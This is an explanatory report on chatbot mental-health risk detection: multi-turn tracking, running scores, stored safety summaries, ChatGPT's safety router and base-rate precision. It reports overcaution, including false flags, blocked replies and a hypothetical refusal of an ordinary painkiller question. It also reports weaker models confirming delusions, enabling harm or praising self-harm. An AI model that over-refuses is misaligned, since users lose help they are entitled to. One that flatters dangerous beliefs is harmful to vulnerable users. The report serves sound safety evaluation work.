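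Across 400 conversations, the cascade caught 92% of those that contained risk and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones. It caught only 57% of the individual messages that contained risk, partly because it was often late. It first flagged risk on the same message as the psychologists in 55% of the risky conversations, one message later in 14% and at least two messages later in 21%.

Areias and colleagues counted a message as risky if even one psychologist thought so. When they required a majority instead, precision for harm to others fell from 84% to 55%, while the results for self-harm hardly changed. So even psychologists often disagree about what counts as a threat, and a detector's apparent accuracy depends heavily on whose judgement it is compared with.

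### When a specialised model is worth having

MindGuard's developers compared it only with other guardrail models, so their results don't show whether a leading general model given the same definitions would do better. *CRADLE Bench* suggests it might. Byun and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 4,000 posts labelled by other language models, which raised the share of test posts it labelled entirely correctly from 73% to 78%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 82% without special training, and a majority vote among those two and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 84.5%.

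The general models' lead may be slightly exaggerated. A psychologist rechecked 131 of the 600 test posts because GPT and Claude had disagreed with the original labels, and any corrections probably brought the labels closer to the models' answers. However, those models date from 2025, and current ones are stronger.

Specialised training therefore seems most valuable for small models that have to check every message quickly. A developer who can afford to run a large general model on the few uncertain messages may gain more from writing a careful policy for that model than from training another classifier.

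## Following risk across messages and conversations

Even a very good detector can miss danger that no single message contains. Suppose a user sends these three requests in one evening:

- "How do I close a savings account?"
- "Help me write a card thanking my sister for everything she's done for me."
- "Can my neighbour just take over my dog, or is there paperwork?"

A classifier that scored each message alone would rightly give all three a risk score near zero. Together, they might come from someone settling their affairs before suicide or, much more often, from someone moving abroad. A system that considered them together couldn't tell which from these messages alone, but it would at least have a reason to ask.

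Earlier messages can also change the meaning of later ones. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) uses 100 four-turn test conversations to cover ten ways this happens. For instance, "it" in a later message can refer back to something dangerous, or a change in the user's health can overturn an earlier judgement.

In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured how well language models respond when signs of distress appear gradually. They wrote a 21-message conversation in which a young person asks for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend. Five passing remarks hinted at depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, in versions from mild to severe. For depression, the remarks were about avoiding people, poor concentration, appetite, motivation and sleep. The five remarks appeared either together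 in the last message or one at a time, in every fifth message.

Two mental-health support workers decided how firm the model's final reply should be, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. The table shows how often the reply was at least as firm as both workers expected.

| Model | All five remarks in the last message | Remarks spread over the conversation |
|---|---:|---:|
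| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers expected almost the same response either way, so they evidently didn't think scattered remarks deserved less concern. GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of the conversations with scattered remarks, but usually less firmly than the workers wanted. Grok 4.3 failed to acknowledge the distress at all in 57% of them.

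Peart and colleagues turned reasoning off and tested the models without the classifiers, memory or standing instructions that finished products use, so ChatGPT may do better than GPT-5.5 did in this test. The standard came from only two people at one London service. Still, four of the six models fell short even though they had the whole conversation available when they wrote their last reply.

### Rereading the whole conversation

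The most direct way to follow risk is to give the detector the full history whenever a message arrives, as MindGuard does. This keeps the user's exact words, so a new message can change how the detector interprets an old one. It also means processing the early messages again and again. If all messages are equally long, checking n of them separately takes n units of reading, while rereading everything each time takes:

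1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2

For 50 messages, rereading the full history each time takes 1,275 units instead of 50. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) scored each exchange separately and acknowledges that this misses the effect of context, but rescoring with the growing history would have needed substantially more long-context model calls. Developers can reduce the computation by reusing earlier results or rereading only the last few messages, although a short window might drop the message about the savings account before the user mentions the dog.

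Accuracy can also fall as a conversation gets longer. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not, up to 200 turns into therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations. The language models' F1 scores fell with depth, while eight clinicians scored 0.86 both at the start and at 200 turns. Eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians at 200 turns. Restating the instructions to 12 leading models reversed a median of 89% of the loss in therapy conversations, so the models may have been losing track of the task more than of what the person had said.

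How a system presents the conversation history also seems to matter. For *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote eight five-message conversations in which suicide risk steadily rose, and four in which the user was very distressed but not suicidal. They gave the conversations to ChatGPT, Gemini and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao in three forms.

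| What the chatbot received | Timely, appropriate help (of 24 risky conversations) | Suicide risk wrongly identified (of 60 replies to non-suicidal users) |
|---|---:|---:|
| The latest message only | 10 | 7 |
| All the user's messages so far, in a new chat, with an instruction to consider them all | 21 | 13 |
| An ordinary continuing chat | 12 | 11 |

The ordinary chat did barely better than the latest message alone. Gathering the messages led to appropriate responses sooner, by the third message in 11 conversations, compared with one conversation in each of the other forms. But it also produced nearly twice as many false alarms as the latest message alone.

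These averages hide large differences between chatbots. Doubao gave timely help in seven fewer of its eight risky conversations when the user's messages came in an ordinary chat than when they were gathered into a list, while ChatGPT gave it in one more. The list version also used a different instruction and left out the chatbot's own replies, among other changes, so the experiment can't show which change helped. A developer could still copy the whole arrangement by giving a separate detector only the user's messages, with fresh instructions each time.

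### Keeping a running score

A running score replaces the history with a number that the system updates after every message. Mind Companion, the supervised therapy avatar, keeps one for each of its six emotions. Kamber and colleagues give the formula as:

new session state = 0.6 × current emotion + 0.4 × previous session state

If the sadness value is 0.2 and the next message scores 0.9, the new value is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If the user then sends a calm message that scores 0.1, the value drops to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.62 = 0.31. The table continues the example and compares it with a rule that keeps the highest score so far.

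| Message | Its own score | Running average | Highest so far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting value | | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Disclosure | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| First calm message | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Second calm message | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Third calm message | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

After two calm messages, the average is already lower than it was before the disclosure. Averaging is reasonable for mood, because people do calm down and the chatbot's tone should follow. But it would be a bad way to track danger, because someone who says they want to die and then asks for a pasta recipe hasn't taken back the first remark.

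Mind Companion also has a long-term state, which supplies the starting value for each session. When a session ends, the system sets the new long-term state to 0.4 times the session state plus 0.6 times the old long-term state. If the session in the table started from a long-term value of 0.2 and ended after the first calm message, the next session would start at about 0.24, only slightly higher than this one did, despite the disclosure.

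Keeping the highest score would preserve mistakes as well as the disclosure. A song lyric that the detector wrongly scored 0.9 would affect the rest of the conversation and, if the system carried the score between chats, every later one. False flags accumulate, as they do in long conversations. If the detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless messages and its errors were independent, a person who sent 2,000 such messages a year would have an 86% chance of at least one lasting false flag in that year.

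Errors probably cluster in some conversations, which makes the problem somewhat smaller. The cascade that Areias and colleagues tested wrongly flagged about 4% of individual safe messages. If those errors were independent, a safe conversation of ten messages would have a 34% chance of a false flag, but the actual rate was 15%. Part of this gap may exist because some of the wrongly flagged messages came from conversations that contained real risk elsewhere.

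Mind Companion uses a separate safety check for emergencies instead of the average. If the check detects a crisis, the user can't resume the conversation until a clinician has reviewed it. This works like a highest-score rule that a human can reset. Clinician review suits a supervised therapy tool but would be hard to provide for hundreds of millions of users. A general chatbot could instead use a second detector to confirm a high score before storing it, and let the score expire unless new evidence renews it. Kamber and colleagues evaluated Mind Companion's replies but not the accuracy of its emotion scores or its safety check.

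Neither rule would catch a gradual build-up of mild signs. If the score starts at 0.2 and five messages each score 0.3, neither the average nor the maximum can rise above 0.3. Mind Companion's safety check would probably miss the build-up too, because it examines only the current message. To detect it, the system has to let evidence add up. If each 0.3 were an independent probability that the user was in danger, the combined probability would be:

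1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 0.83

Five complaints about the same sleepless night aren't independent, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) found a similar dependence in chatbots' replies. Across 705 conversations, risk factors in one reply tended to recur in the next and to appear together. A single detection was weak evidence of harm, but repeated detections revealed a pattern that scoring each reply separately missed.

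Counting different signs is safer than adding up scores for the same one. British domestic-abuse workers count different signs with the DASH checklist, which Peart and colleagues describe. A worker would normally refer a case to a meeting of several agencies if 14 or more answers are "yes", but can also use professional judgement to refer a case with fewer.

### Written summaries and notes between chats

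A written summary can record why a score rose, which the score itself doesn't show. *PsychēChat* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a counselling system that updates an "Emotion Memory" after each turn with the user's current emotions, recent shifts and their likely causes. In one example, an unemployed person asks "Am I a failure?", then adds "Maybe it's just for now", and finally asks "Am I even worth believing in?" A running average might show distress dipping and rising again, but the written record can show that the person tried to comfort themselves and ended up doubting their own worth.

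PsychēChat's training data are poorly suited to safety work, though. Xia and colleagues trained it on 1,003 simulated counselling sessions after discarding those in which the user still had negative emotions at the end. The system therefore had no examples of someone getting steadily worse until the conversation ended.

A general chatbot could keep a similar summary of anything the user mentions about their wellbeing and check it before each reply. Peart and colleagues propose testing this, but they warn that the chatbot might start raising concerns about minor remarks, such as a mention of one late night. They recommend including test conversations in which several mild remarks do not indicate a risk, even taken together.

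Notes from earlier chats can also help a chatbot recognize a worrying request that may otherwise look ordinary in a new chat. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short, factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern, which at launch meant suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for "a limited time" without specifying how long, and turning off memory doesn't stop ChatGPT from using earlier chats this way, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

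OpenAI reported these improvements in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---:|---:|
| Long single chats | 50% | 16% |
| Across several chats, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

These are relative gains on internal tests that OpenAI designed to be difficult, and the company gave no starting rates. A 50% gain could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 6% to 9%. OpenAI also retrained ChatGPT to make better use of context. The gains in single chats presumably come from that training, and the gains across chats from both the training and the notes.

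Other evidence suggests that long chats have become less of a problem for ChatGPT. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes a 40-turn OpenAI test in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew, while the October version stayed more stable. The ChatGPT results that Liu and colleagues collected in mid-2026 are consistent with this, but they come from only eight risky conversations.

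In more than 4,000 evaluations, the safety summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average could reflect a minor weakness, if about two-thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest 5, or a serious one, if one in six scored 1 and the rest 5.

A factual error in a stored note could make a chatbot too cautious or not cautious enough. If a user wrote that their brother had attempted suicide and the note attributed the attempt to the user, ChatGPT might later refuse an ordinary question about painkillers for a bad back. If a user disclosed a plan and the note described it as part of a novel, ChatGPT would start the next chat with false evidence that the user was safe. When a model misreads something in the current chat, the original words are still there and the user can correct it, but a model that receives only the note has nothing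 to check it against.

OpenAI found no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries rarely make everyday replies worse, but harm to the few people whose summaries were wrong would barely show up in an average.

Notes would be safer if they stuck closely to what the user wrote because, as Morrin points out, a transcript can't reliably show a person's mental state. "Said on 3 May that they had stopped eating" is a better note than "suicidal", and a later model can weigh it against what has happened since.

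Deleting notes after a set time limits how long a wrong note can do harm, but it also discards correct ones. Morrin describes people drifting into delusions or suicidal crises over days or weeks, so a chatbot that kept notes for only a day would miss much of the pattern. If it kept them for years, it could remain cautious long after the person had recovered.

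## What the system does with the result

A risk score or safety note affects the user only when the system acts on it. The actions range from slightly changing the tone of the reply to having a human read the conversation. Stronger actions do more harm when the system has misjudged someone, so a developer would normally set a higher threshold for them.

| Action | What the user notices | Cost if the system is wrong |
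|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the tone | A gentler or plainer reply | Slight awkwardness |
| Adding guidance to the prompt | A question, or a suggestion to seek support | An unwanted question |
| Switching models | A different style, sometimes a longer wait | Losing the model the user chose |
| Showing a crisis banner | Helpline details beside the chat | A distraction |
| Blocking the ordinary reply | Fixed safety text | No answer to the question |
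| Human review | Perhaps nothing at first | A stranger has read a private conversation |

The order is only rough. A banner is easier to notice than a change of model, for instance, but it leaves the answer alone.

Adjusting the tone is the simplest action, because the model only has to write differently. A user who wants help finishing a letter can get a brisk draft if they have been complaining about a manager, but the reply should be slower and warmer if they have been talking about saying goodbye to family. However, *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which training models to be warmer also made them more likely to agree with false beliefs. A chatbot that responds to sadness only by being kinder may therefore agree with a sad user's dangerous false beliefs.

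### Adding guidance to the prompt

Guidance goes further than tone by specifying what the reply should try to achieve. EthicMind, the research system that assesses the user at every turn, produces it in three steps:

1. Analyse: (c, e, r) = A(D)
2. Plan: s = P(D, c, e, r)
3. Reply: a = G(D, s, c, e, r)

D is the conversation so far, c is the risk category, e is the description of the user's emotion, r is the set of rules of thumb, s is the strategy, and a is the answer.

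Deng and colleagues give each of the six risk categories three starting strategies. For potentially harmful behaviour, the strategies are to encourage positive change, suggest small coping steps and frame a goal. For a moral dilemma, one is to set out the pros and cons. The planner picks a starting strategy on the first turn and writes its own from the second, so the approach can change with the conversation.

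The motivating example for EthicMind is a user who has witnessed an overdose and feels both numb and torn about what to do. An older chatbot, Cosmo, replied that it was wrong to keep quiet and let others suffer. That may be ethically right, but it sounds like blame to someone in shock. EthicMind's planner would receive the user's emotional state as well as the moral problem. With GPT-4o as the base model, scores rose from 6.83 to 7.31 for ethical guidance and from 6.99 to 7.35 for empathy. Respectfulness barely changed, and it fell slightly with Llama 3.3 70B as the base model.

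EthicMind seems better suited to moral problems than to crises. Its categories mostly describe conduct, such as breaking the law or being disrespectful, and a suicidal user may have done nothing wrong. The closest category would be potentially harmful behaviour, but its starting strategies don't include asking whether the person is safe. The strategies for harmless conversations include humour, so if the analysis missed an indirect disclosure, EthicMind could reply with a joke.

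### When distress is part of a delusion

Guidance can help only if the assessment behind it identifies what makes the conversation dangerous. *Lost in Delusion* tests this with users whose distress involves a delusion, a firmly held belief that does not match reality.

Aquilina and colleagues collected 40 reported cases in which people developed or deepened delusions while using a chatbot. They had a language model recombine features of these cases into 30 fictional people. Ten believed they were in a real relationship with the chatbot, 11 believed it was conscious, and nine believed they had a divine mission. Another language model then played each person in 16-turn conversations, which began with small talk and ended with four turns that hinted at suicide, self-harm or harm to someone else.

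Each person appeared in two versions that started with the same small talk and followed the same instructions about distress, but only one included the delusion. The researchers generated 4,200 conversations with six models that had reasoning turned off. They also varied how quickly the distress grew, which made little difference on average.

An LLM judge scored each reply on whether it confirmed the delusion, whether it enabled harm, and whether it suggested professional or social support. Its safety scores agreed well with human annotators' scores (alphas of 0.72 to 0.82). The table covers the last four turns, when the danger was greatest.

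| Model | Replies suggesting support, distress only | Replies suggesting support, with delusion | Confirmation of the delusion (0 to 2) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 71% | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 49% | 0.69 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 42% | 12% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3 30B | 29% | 6% | 1.21 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were almost unaffected, and neither enabled harm in these turns. OLMo and Qwen nearly stopped suggesting support. In conversations where distress rose at an even pace, OLMo's rate of suggesting support fell from 37.2% to 8.3%. Some of the worst results came from delusions about a divine mission, where OLMo suggested support in only 5% of its replies and Qwen in 3%. The delusional messages contained slightly more suicide-related words than the others, so a lack of warning words doesn't explain the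 lower rates.

The failures could also start well before the crisis. One simulated user said she had skipped lunch because she was too busy texting the chatbot, and that texting it satisfied her in a way food never could. OLMo replied that a good chat is sometimes the best nourishment.

When Aquilina and colleagues had the four open-weight models rate the user's distress before replying, the models gave the highest rating to 94 to 100% of the final turns without delusion and 88 to 99% of those with it. The weaker models therefore detected the distress about equally often in both cases, but acted on it much less often when it came with a delusion.

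The researchers then tried eight set-ups on these four models to see whether an assessment could close the gap. They left out Claude and GPT-5.5, which had little room to improve. In most set-ups, the model first wrote something about the conversation, and the system added this text to the instructions for the reply.

| What came before the reply | Support suggested, distress only | Support suggested, with delusion | Delusion confirmed (0 to 2) | Harm enabled, with delusion (0 to 2) |
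|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing extra | 47% | 36% | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Guidance only | 46% | 34% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Distress assessment | 58% | 38% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Distress assessment and guidance | 58% | 43% | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Delusion assessment | 47% | 39% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Delusion assessment and guidance | 58% | 45% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Fixed safety instruction | 53% | 40% | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Summary of the conversation | 41% | 28% | 0.94 | 0.57 |

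The support figures cover the last four turns, and the other two columns cover the delusional conversations as a whole.

Assessing distress helped ordinary distressed users far more than delusional ones. In the statistical analysis, it multiplied the odds of a worse harm rating by 0.36 when there was no delusion. With a delusion, a second factor of 2.69 applied:

0.36 × 2.69 ≈ 0.97

An odds ratio of 1 means no change, so the benefit disappeared almost entirely. Delusional users were no worse off than with no assessment, so Aquilina and colleagues go too far when they write that this approach "backfires".

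Asking the model to recommend how to respond, as well as assess distress, didn't fix the problem. In delusional conversations, only 3.7% of the recommendations that followed a distress assessment contained any term related to delusion. One simulated student who had stopped eating believed that only the chatbot was real. Llama 3.1 8B correctly rated his distress as moderate and recommended listening and validating his emotions, but the reply that followed also validated his delusion.

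Assessing delusion and adding guidance gave the best results. In one example, a simulated user believed that God had chosen her to remove her mother from medical care. Qwen called her a "guardian of the unseen" without an assessment, but with one it urged her to talk to a mental-health professional before doing anything irreversible. The assessment may not account for the whole difference, because the simulated user responds to each reply and the two conversations had already diverged by then.

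The best set-up only partly fixed the problem. It clearly reduced confirmation of delusions, but it raised the rate of suggesting support to delusional users only to 45%, slightly below the 47% that the same models reached without help for users in ordinary distress. Whether it increased support more for delusional users than for others depended on the judge. The difference was not statistically significant with the main judge (p = 0.098) but was with another (p = 0.001). A fixed safety instruction, which needs no extra pass through the model, did about as well for delusional users as assessing distress and writing guidance. A developer who can't run two passes per message could reasonably start with the fixed instruction.

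How well a delusion check works also depends on how well the model detects delusion. OLMo missed 80% of delusional messages, and Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users with no delusion. One of the wrongly flagged messages came from a woman who wanted to try sage and lavender oil instead of hospital medicine for her ill mother. Her plan warranted a conversation about safety, but Llama labelled her delusional and questioned her belief that the doctors had given up. Qwen gave the most dangerous replies in the main test but detected delusion well when asked, with an F1 of 0.87, so its problem was mostly that nothing prompted it to check.

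Aquilina and colleagues suggest that the longer a model keeps accepting a user's premises, the harder it becomes for the model to depart from them. In their 50 matched pairs of conversations, after at least four accepting replies in a row, models suggested support in 24% of replies to delusional users and 60% of replies to the others. This fits their explanation, but the analysis combined all six models, and those that accept delusions most readily may also rarely suggest help at any stage. If the explanation is right, a classifier that responds only to an explicit crisis would intervene too late.

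### How ChatGPT's safety routing has changed

The system can also pass the message to a model that handles such conversations better. OpenAI announced on 2 September 2025 that ChatGPT would do this. The week before, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued the company, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported. If ChatGPT detected, for example, "signs of acute distress", a reasoning model would answer, whichever model the user had selected, because OpenAI had found in tests that reasoning models applied safety guidelines more consistently.

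By the end of September, a wider range of messages could trigger a switch to another model. According to *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a critical account by a user, lex-au, users reported on 27 September that ChatGPT was silently sending some prompts to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the next day that OpenAI was testing a safety router. In the statement that Willison quotes, Turley said the router applied to "sensitive and emotional topics" and could choose either a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for them. It routed each message separately, so the user's chosen model could write the next reply.

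The new wording covered far more people. Someone describing a breakup or an old bereavement is discussing an emotional topic, but usually isn't in acute distress. Heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger a switch, and that many people had emotional conversations with ChatGPT as if it were a partner. When GPT-5 arrived, some users had complained of losing a boyfriend or girlfriend, and OpenAI had let them keep using the older GPT-4o. The router could now replace GPT-4o in the conversations they had kept it for.

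Subscribers objected that they were paying to choose a model but couldn't turn the router off or easily tell when it had acted. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who called the model picker "basically UI theater". Turley replied that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. But as The Decoder pointed out, the change of model became obvious only if the user asked, and people don't usually ask unless they suspect something. Labeling rerouted replies would have met much of the objection without weakening the protection. The case for an off switch is weaker, because people in crisis could use it too.

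On 3 October, OpenAI changed where the messages went. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, had made it as good as the reasoning model at handling distress. The router therefore began sending distressed messages to GPT-5 Instant, which could answer sooner. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives scores for the August and October versions:

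| Test | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |

OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary traffic. Still, the August scores for mental health and emotional reliance suggest there was good reason to move some conversations to another model.

In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router from the Free and Go plans, which covered most users. The Decoder reported that this also ended the routing of distressed messages on those plans. OpenAI justified the change by saying that its new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored at least as well as reasoning models on most safety benchmarks. The company also had commercial reasons. The router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, which was expensive, and a source said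 the longer waits had reduced daily use.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so subscribers who had objected to losing it mid-conversation lost it completely. By August, a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, handled both quick and slower replies for Plus and Pro subscribers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026).

On 14 September 2026, OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro users from quick replies to reasoning, but ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes", according to its release notes, *ChatGPT — 更新紀錄*. The notes don't specify what triggers a safety switch or which model takes over. Since October, ordinary chats have used GPT-6 Sol on the main paid plans and GPT-6 Luna on Free and Go. It is unclear whether ChatGPT ever sends distressed messages from free users to another model now.

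OpenAI seems to rely much more on training than it did in 2025. In May 2026, it described its work on sensitive conversations as training the default model to notice risk in context and use safety summaries, and didn't mention switching models. Keeping the same model avoids a jarring change of style mid-conversation, but it also makes the protection harder for users to notice or dispute, because they only see more cautious answers.

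### Banners, blocked replies and human review

A crisis banner offers help without changing the chatbot's answer. Claude's appears when a classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, but Anthropic also designed it to cover fiction about suicide and concern for someone else. So the novelist with a despairing character and the user whose friend wants to die would probably both see it. The novelist can ignore it and keep writing. A trigger this broad would be unreasonable for blocking replies, but it suits a banner because false alarms do little harm.

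Anian, the support system for people during pregnancy and after birth, takes much stronger action. At a moderate or high risk rating, it replaces the model's reply with fixed safety text and switches off the synthetic voice that normally reads replies aloud. Below that level, it chooses ordinary support to match the user's state, such as a breathing exercise for worry or a self-compassion exercise for shame.

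Wang and colleagues added rules to recognise exaggeration, negation, quotation and talk about other people, so that a figure of speech doesn't block the conversation. Their system, Anian, rates a missing reading as "unknown" and ranks it below every other rating, so a failed speech service can't lower a high rating from the text. But if the combined rating is unknown, the system allows an ordinary reply. A more cautious design would hold the reply when a safety check fails.

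Clinicians can check every word of a fixed text in advance, so it can never praise self-harm, as some replies in *Lost in Delusion* did. But it can't answer what the user said. A new mother who admits she is frightened of being alone with her baby would get the same text as someone with quite different fears. Wang and colleagues planned to compare Anian with and without blocking but had not yet done so, and there is no evidence so far that users fare better with the fixed text.

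Whether blocking a reply makes sense probably depends on the model. Replacing the reply with a plain safety message would be a clear improvement for a model like OLMo or Qwen3 30B, but if a model already suggests support in nearly every dangerous exchange, blocking would mostly remove a more personal answer. Developers could also let the model respond and place approved crisis details underneath.

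Human review is the slowest of these actions, but a trained person can judge ambiguous cases and arrange help that no chatbot can. Mind Companion and Cerebral could rely on it because they had clinical staff. Operators of general chatbots alert reviewers, parents or the police in only a small minority of cases.

### How a safety response can go wrong

There is little published evidence on how people in distress react to these responses. In 2025, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. The technology newsletter Platformer judged that such messages seemed better than nothing but were easy to ignore. The fact that a hotline message was sent does not show whether the person called, felt better or was safer an hour later.

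Experts don't always agree on what a good response is. The physicians and psychologists who assessed ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI disagreed about whether a reply was desirable as much as 29% of the time, Platformer reported. So a developer can't assume that a reply one clinician approves would satisfy another, let alone the user.

The most worrying possible effect of a scripted hotline message is that the user stops talking. Someone who has just admitted for the first time that they want to die may take the message as a sign that they have said something unacceptable. Repeating it could make this worse, especially if the person has already tried the hotline or explained why they are afraid to call. The chatbot has no record of what happens to people after they stop talking, so a developer could easily mistake their silence for a sign that the message worked.

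*Lost in Delusion* gives an example of two replies that were safe but cold. A cybersecurity consultant who was sleeping badly and living on cereal said that his connection with the chatbot was the only thing holding him together. Claude Haiku 4.5 called this a warning sign and explained that it had anticipated one of his needs through pattern matching. When he insisted that the model was becoming aware, it replied, "I can't be your lifeline. You deserve actual human support." Neither reply confirmed the delusion or enabled harm, but the judge found no emotional validation in either.

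GPT-5.5 was just as safe but less cold. One simulated user who was hurting herself refused to call anyone because she thought they would only try to fix her, and she wanted the chatbot to understand her. GPT-5.5 replied that it could understand this without agreeing that she should keep hurting herself. It said she could text a crisis line instead of calling, and suggested starting with "I don't want advice."

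In the delusional exchanges that Aquilina and colleagues compared, Claude scored 0.71 for dismissing emotions and GPT-5.5 scored 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 2. The difference is only suggestive because human annotators agreed poorly about dismissiveness (alpha = 0.27). The simulated users also had to keep talking for all 16 turns, however cold the replies were, so the experiment couldn't show whether a real person would have left.

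The closest evidence from real use is a claim by The Decoder's source that ordinary users came back less often because reasoning models kept them waiting. If so, a person in crisis may not wait either. OpenAI gave speed as its reason for sending distressed messages to GPT-5 Instant. But the drop in use came from all kinds of questions, and people in distress may be more patient than other users or much less patient.

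## False alarms and missed cases when risk is rare

A general chatbot will often give safety responses to people who don't need them, even if its classifier is good. This happens mainly because the base rate, the share of messages that are truly risky, is low. Even a small error rate on the many harmless messages can then produce far more flags than the risky messages do.

A classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on three numbers:

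precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a classifier checked a million ChatGPT messages with 90% recall and a 3.1% false positive rate, as MindGuard 8B achieved on its test conversations, it would catch about 450 of the roughly 500 messages with these signs, miss about 50, and wrongly flag about 31,000 others.

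| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly risky | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless | 30,985 | 968,515 | 999,500 |
| Total | 31,435 | 968,565 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 31,435 flags, 450 are correct, a precision of about 1.4%, or 69 false alarms for every correct flag. In MindGuard's test conversations, 3.7% of messages were unsafe, and at that base rate the same classifier would have a precision of about 53%. To reach 50% precision at the lower base rate, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 450 of the 999,500 harmless messages, a false positive rate of 0.045%.

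The unflagged messages look reassuring, since 99.995% of them are harmless. But 99.95% of all the messages were harmless before anyone checked them.

A second check can remove many false alarms. If another detector with the same error rates examined the 31,435 flagged messages, it would keep 405 risky ones and about 960 harmless ones. Precision would rise to 30%, while overall recall would fall to 81%. To reach 50% precision, the second detector would need a false positive rate of about 1.3%.

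Even this is optimistic, because the harmless messages that reach the second detector are those the first wrongly flagged, such as song lyrics or a novelist's dialogue. A similar detector would repeat many of the same mistakes, so the second should probably use different evidence, such as earlier turns in the conversation. Cerebral's second stage raised precision from under 6% to 66%, but crisis messages made up roughly 0.5% of what its patients sent, about ten times OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT.

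The 1.4% is only an illustration, because error rates measured on one population may not hold for another. MindGuard's 3.1% comes from psychologists playing patients in therapy. Most harmless ChatGPT messages are about topics such as recipes and emails, which are easier to recognise as harmless, so the false positive rate could be much lower. But ChatGPT also receives horror stories and questions from nurses, which are harder to recognise as harmless. Its users may also hint at their distress less clearly than the psychologists did, which would reduce recall.

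Medical research shows that a model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the population used to test it. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 53 studies that used patient records and similar data. For self-harm, average recall was 82% in studies that compared selected cases with selected controls, but only 46% in studies that followed whole groups of people. In one study of 600 children in American emergency departments, 47% had harmed themselves and precision was 90%. If the self-harm rate were instead 2.1%, the average in the whole-group studies, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 18%.

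### How common risk is on ChatGPT

OpenAI published its estimates in October 2025 and does not appear to have updated them since.

| Possible signs | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suicide risk | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide risk, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without intent. The groups overlap, so adding the rows would count some people twice. If the rates still held when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, about 1.35 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 630,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

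OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change. It says the underlying problem is a trade-off between precision and recall: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

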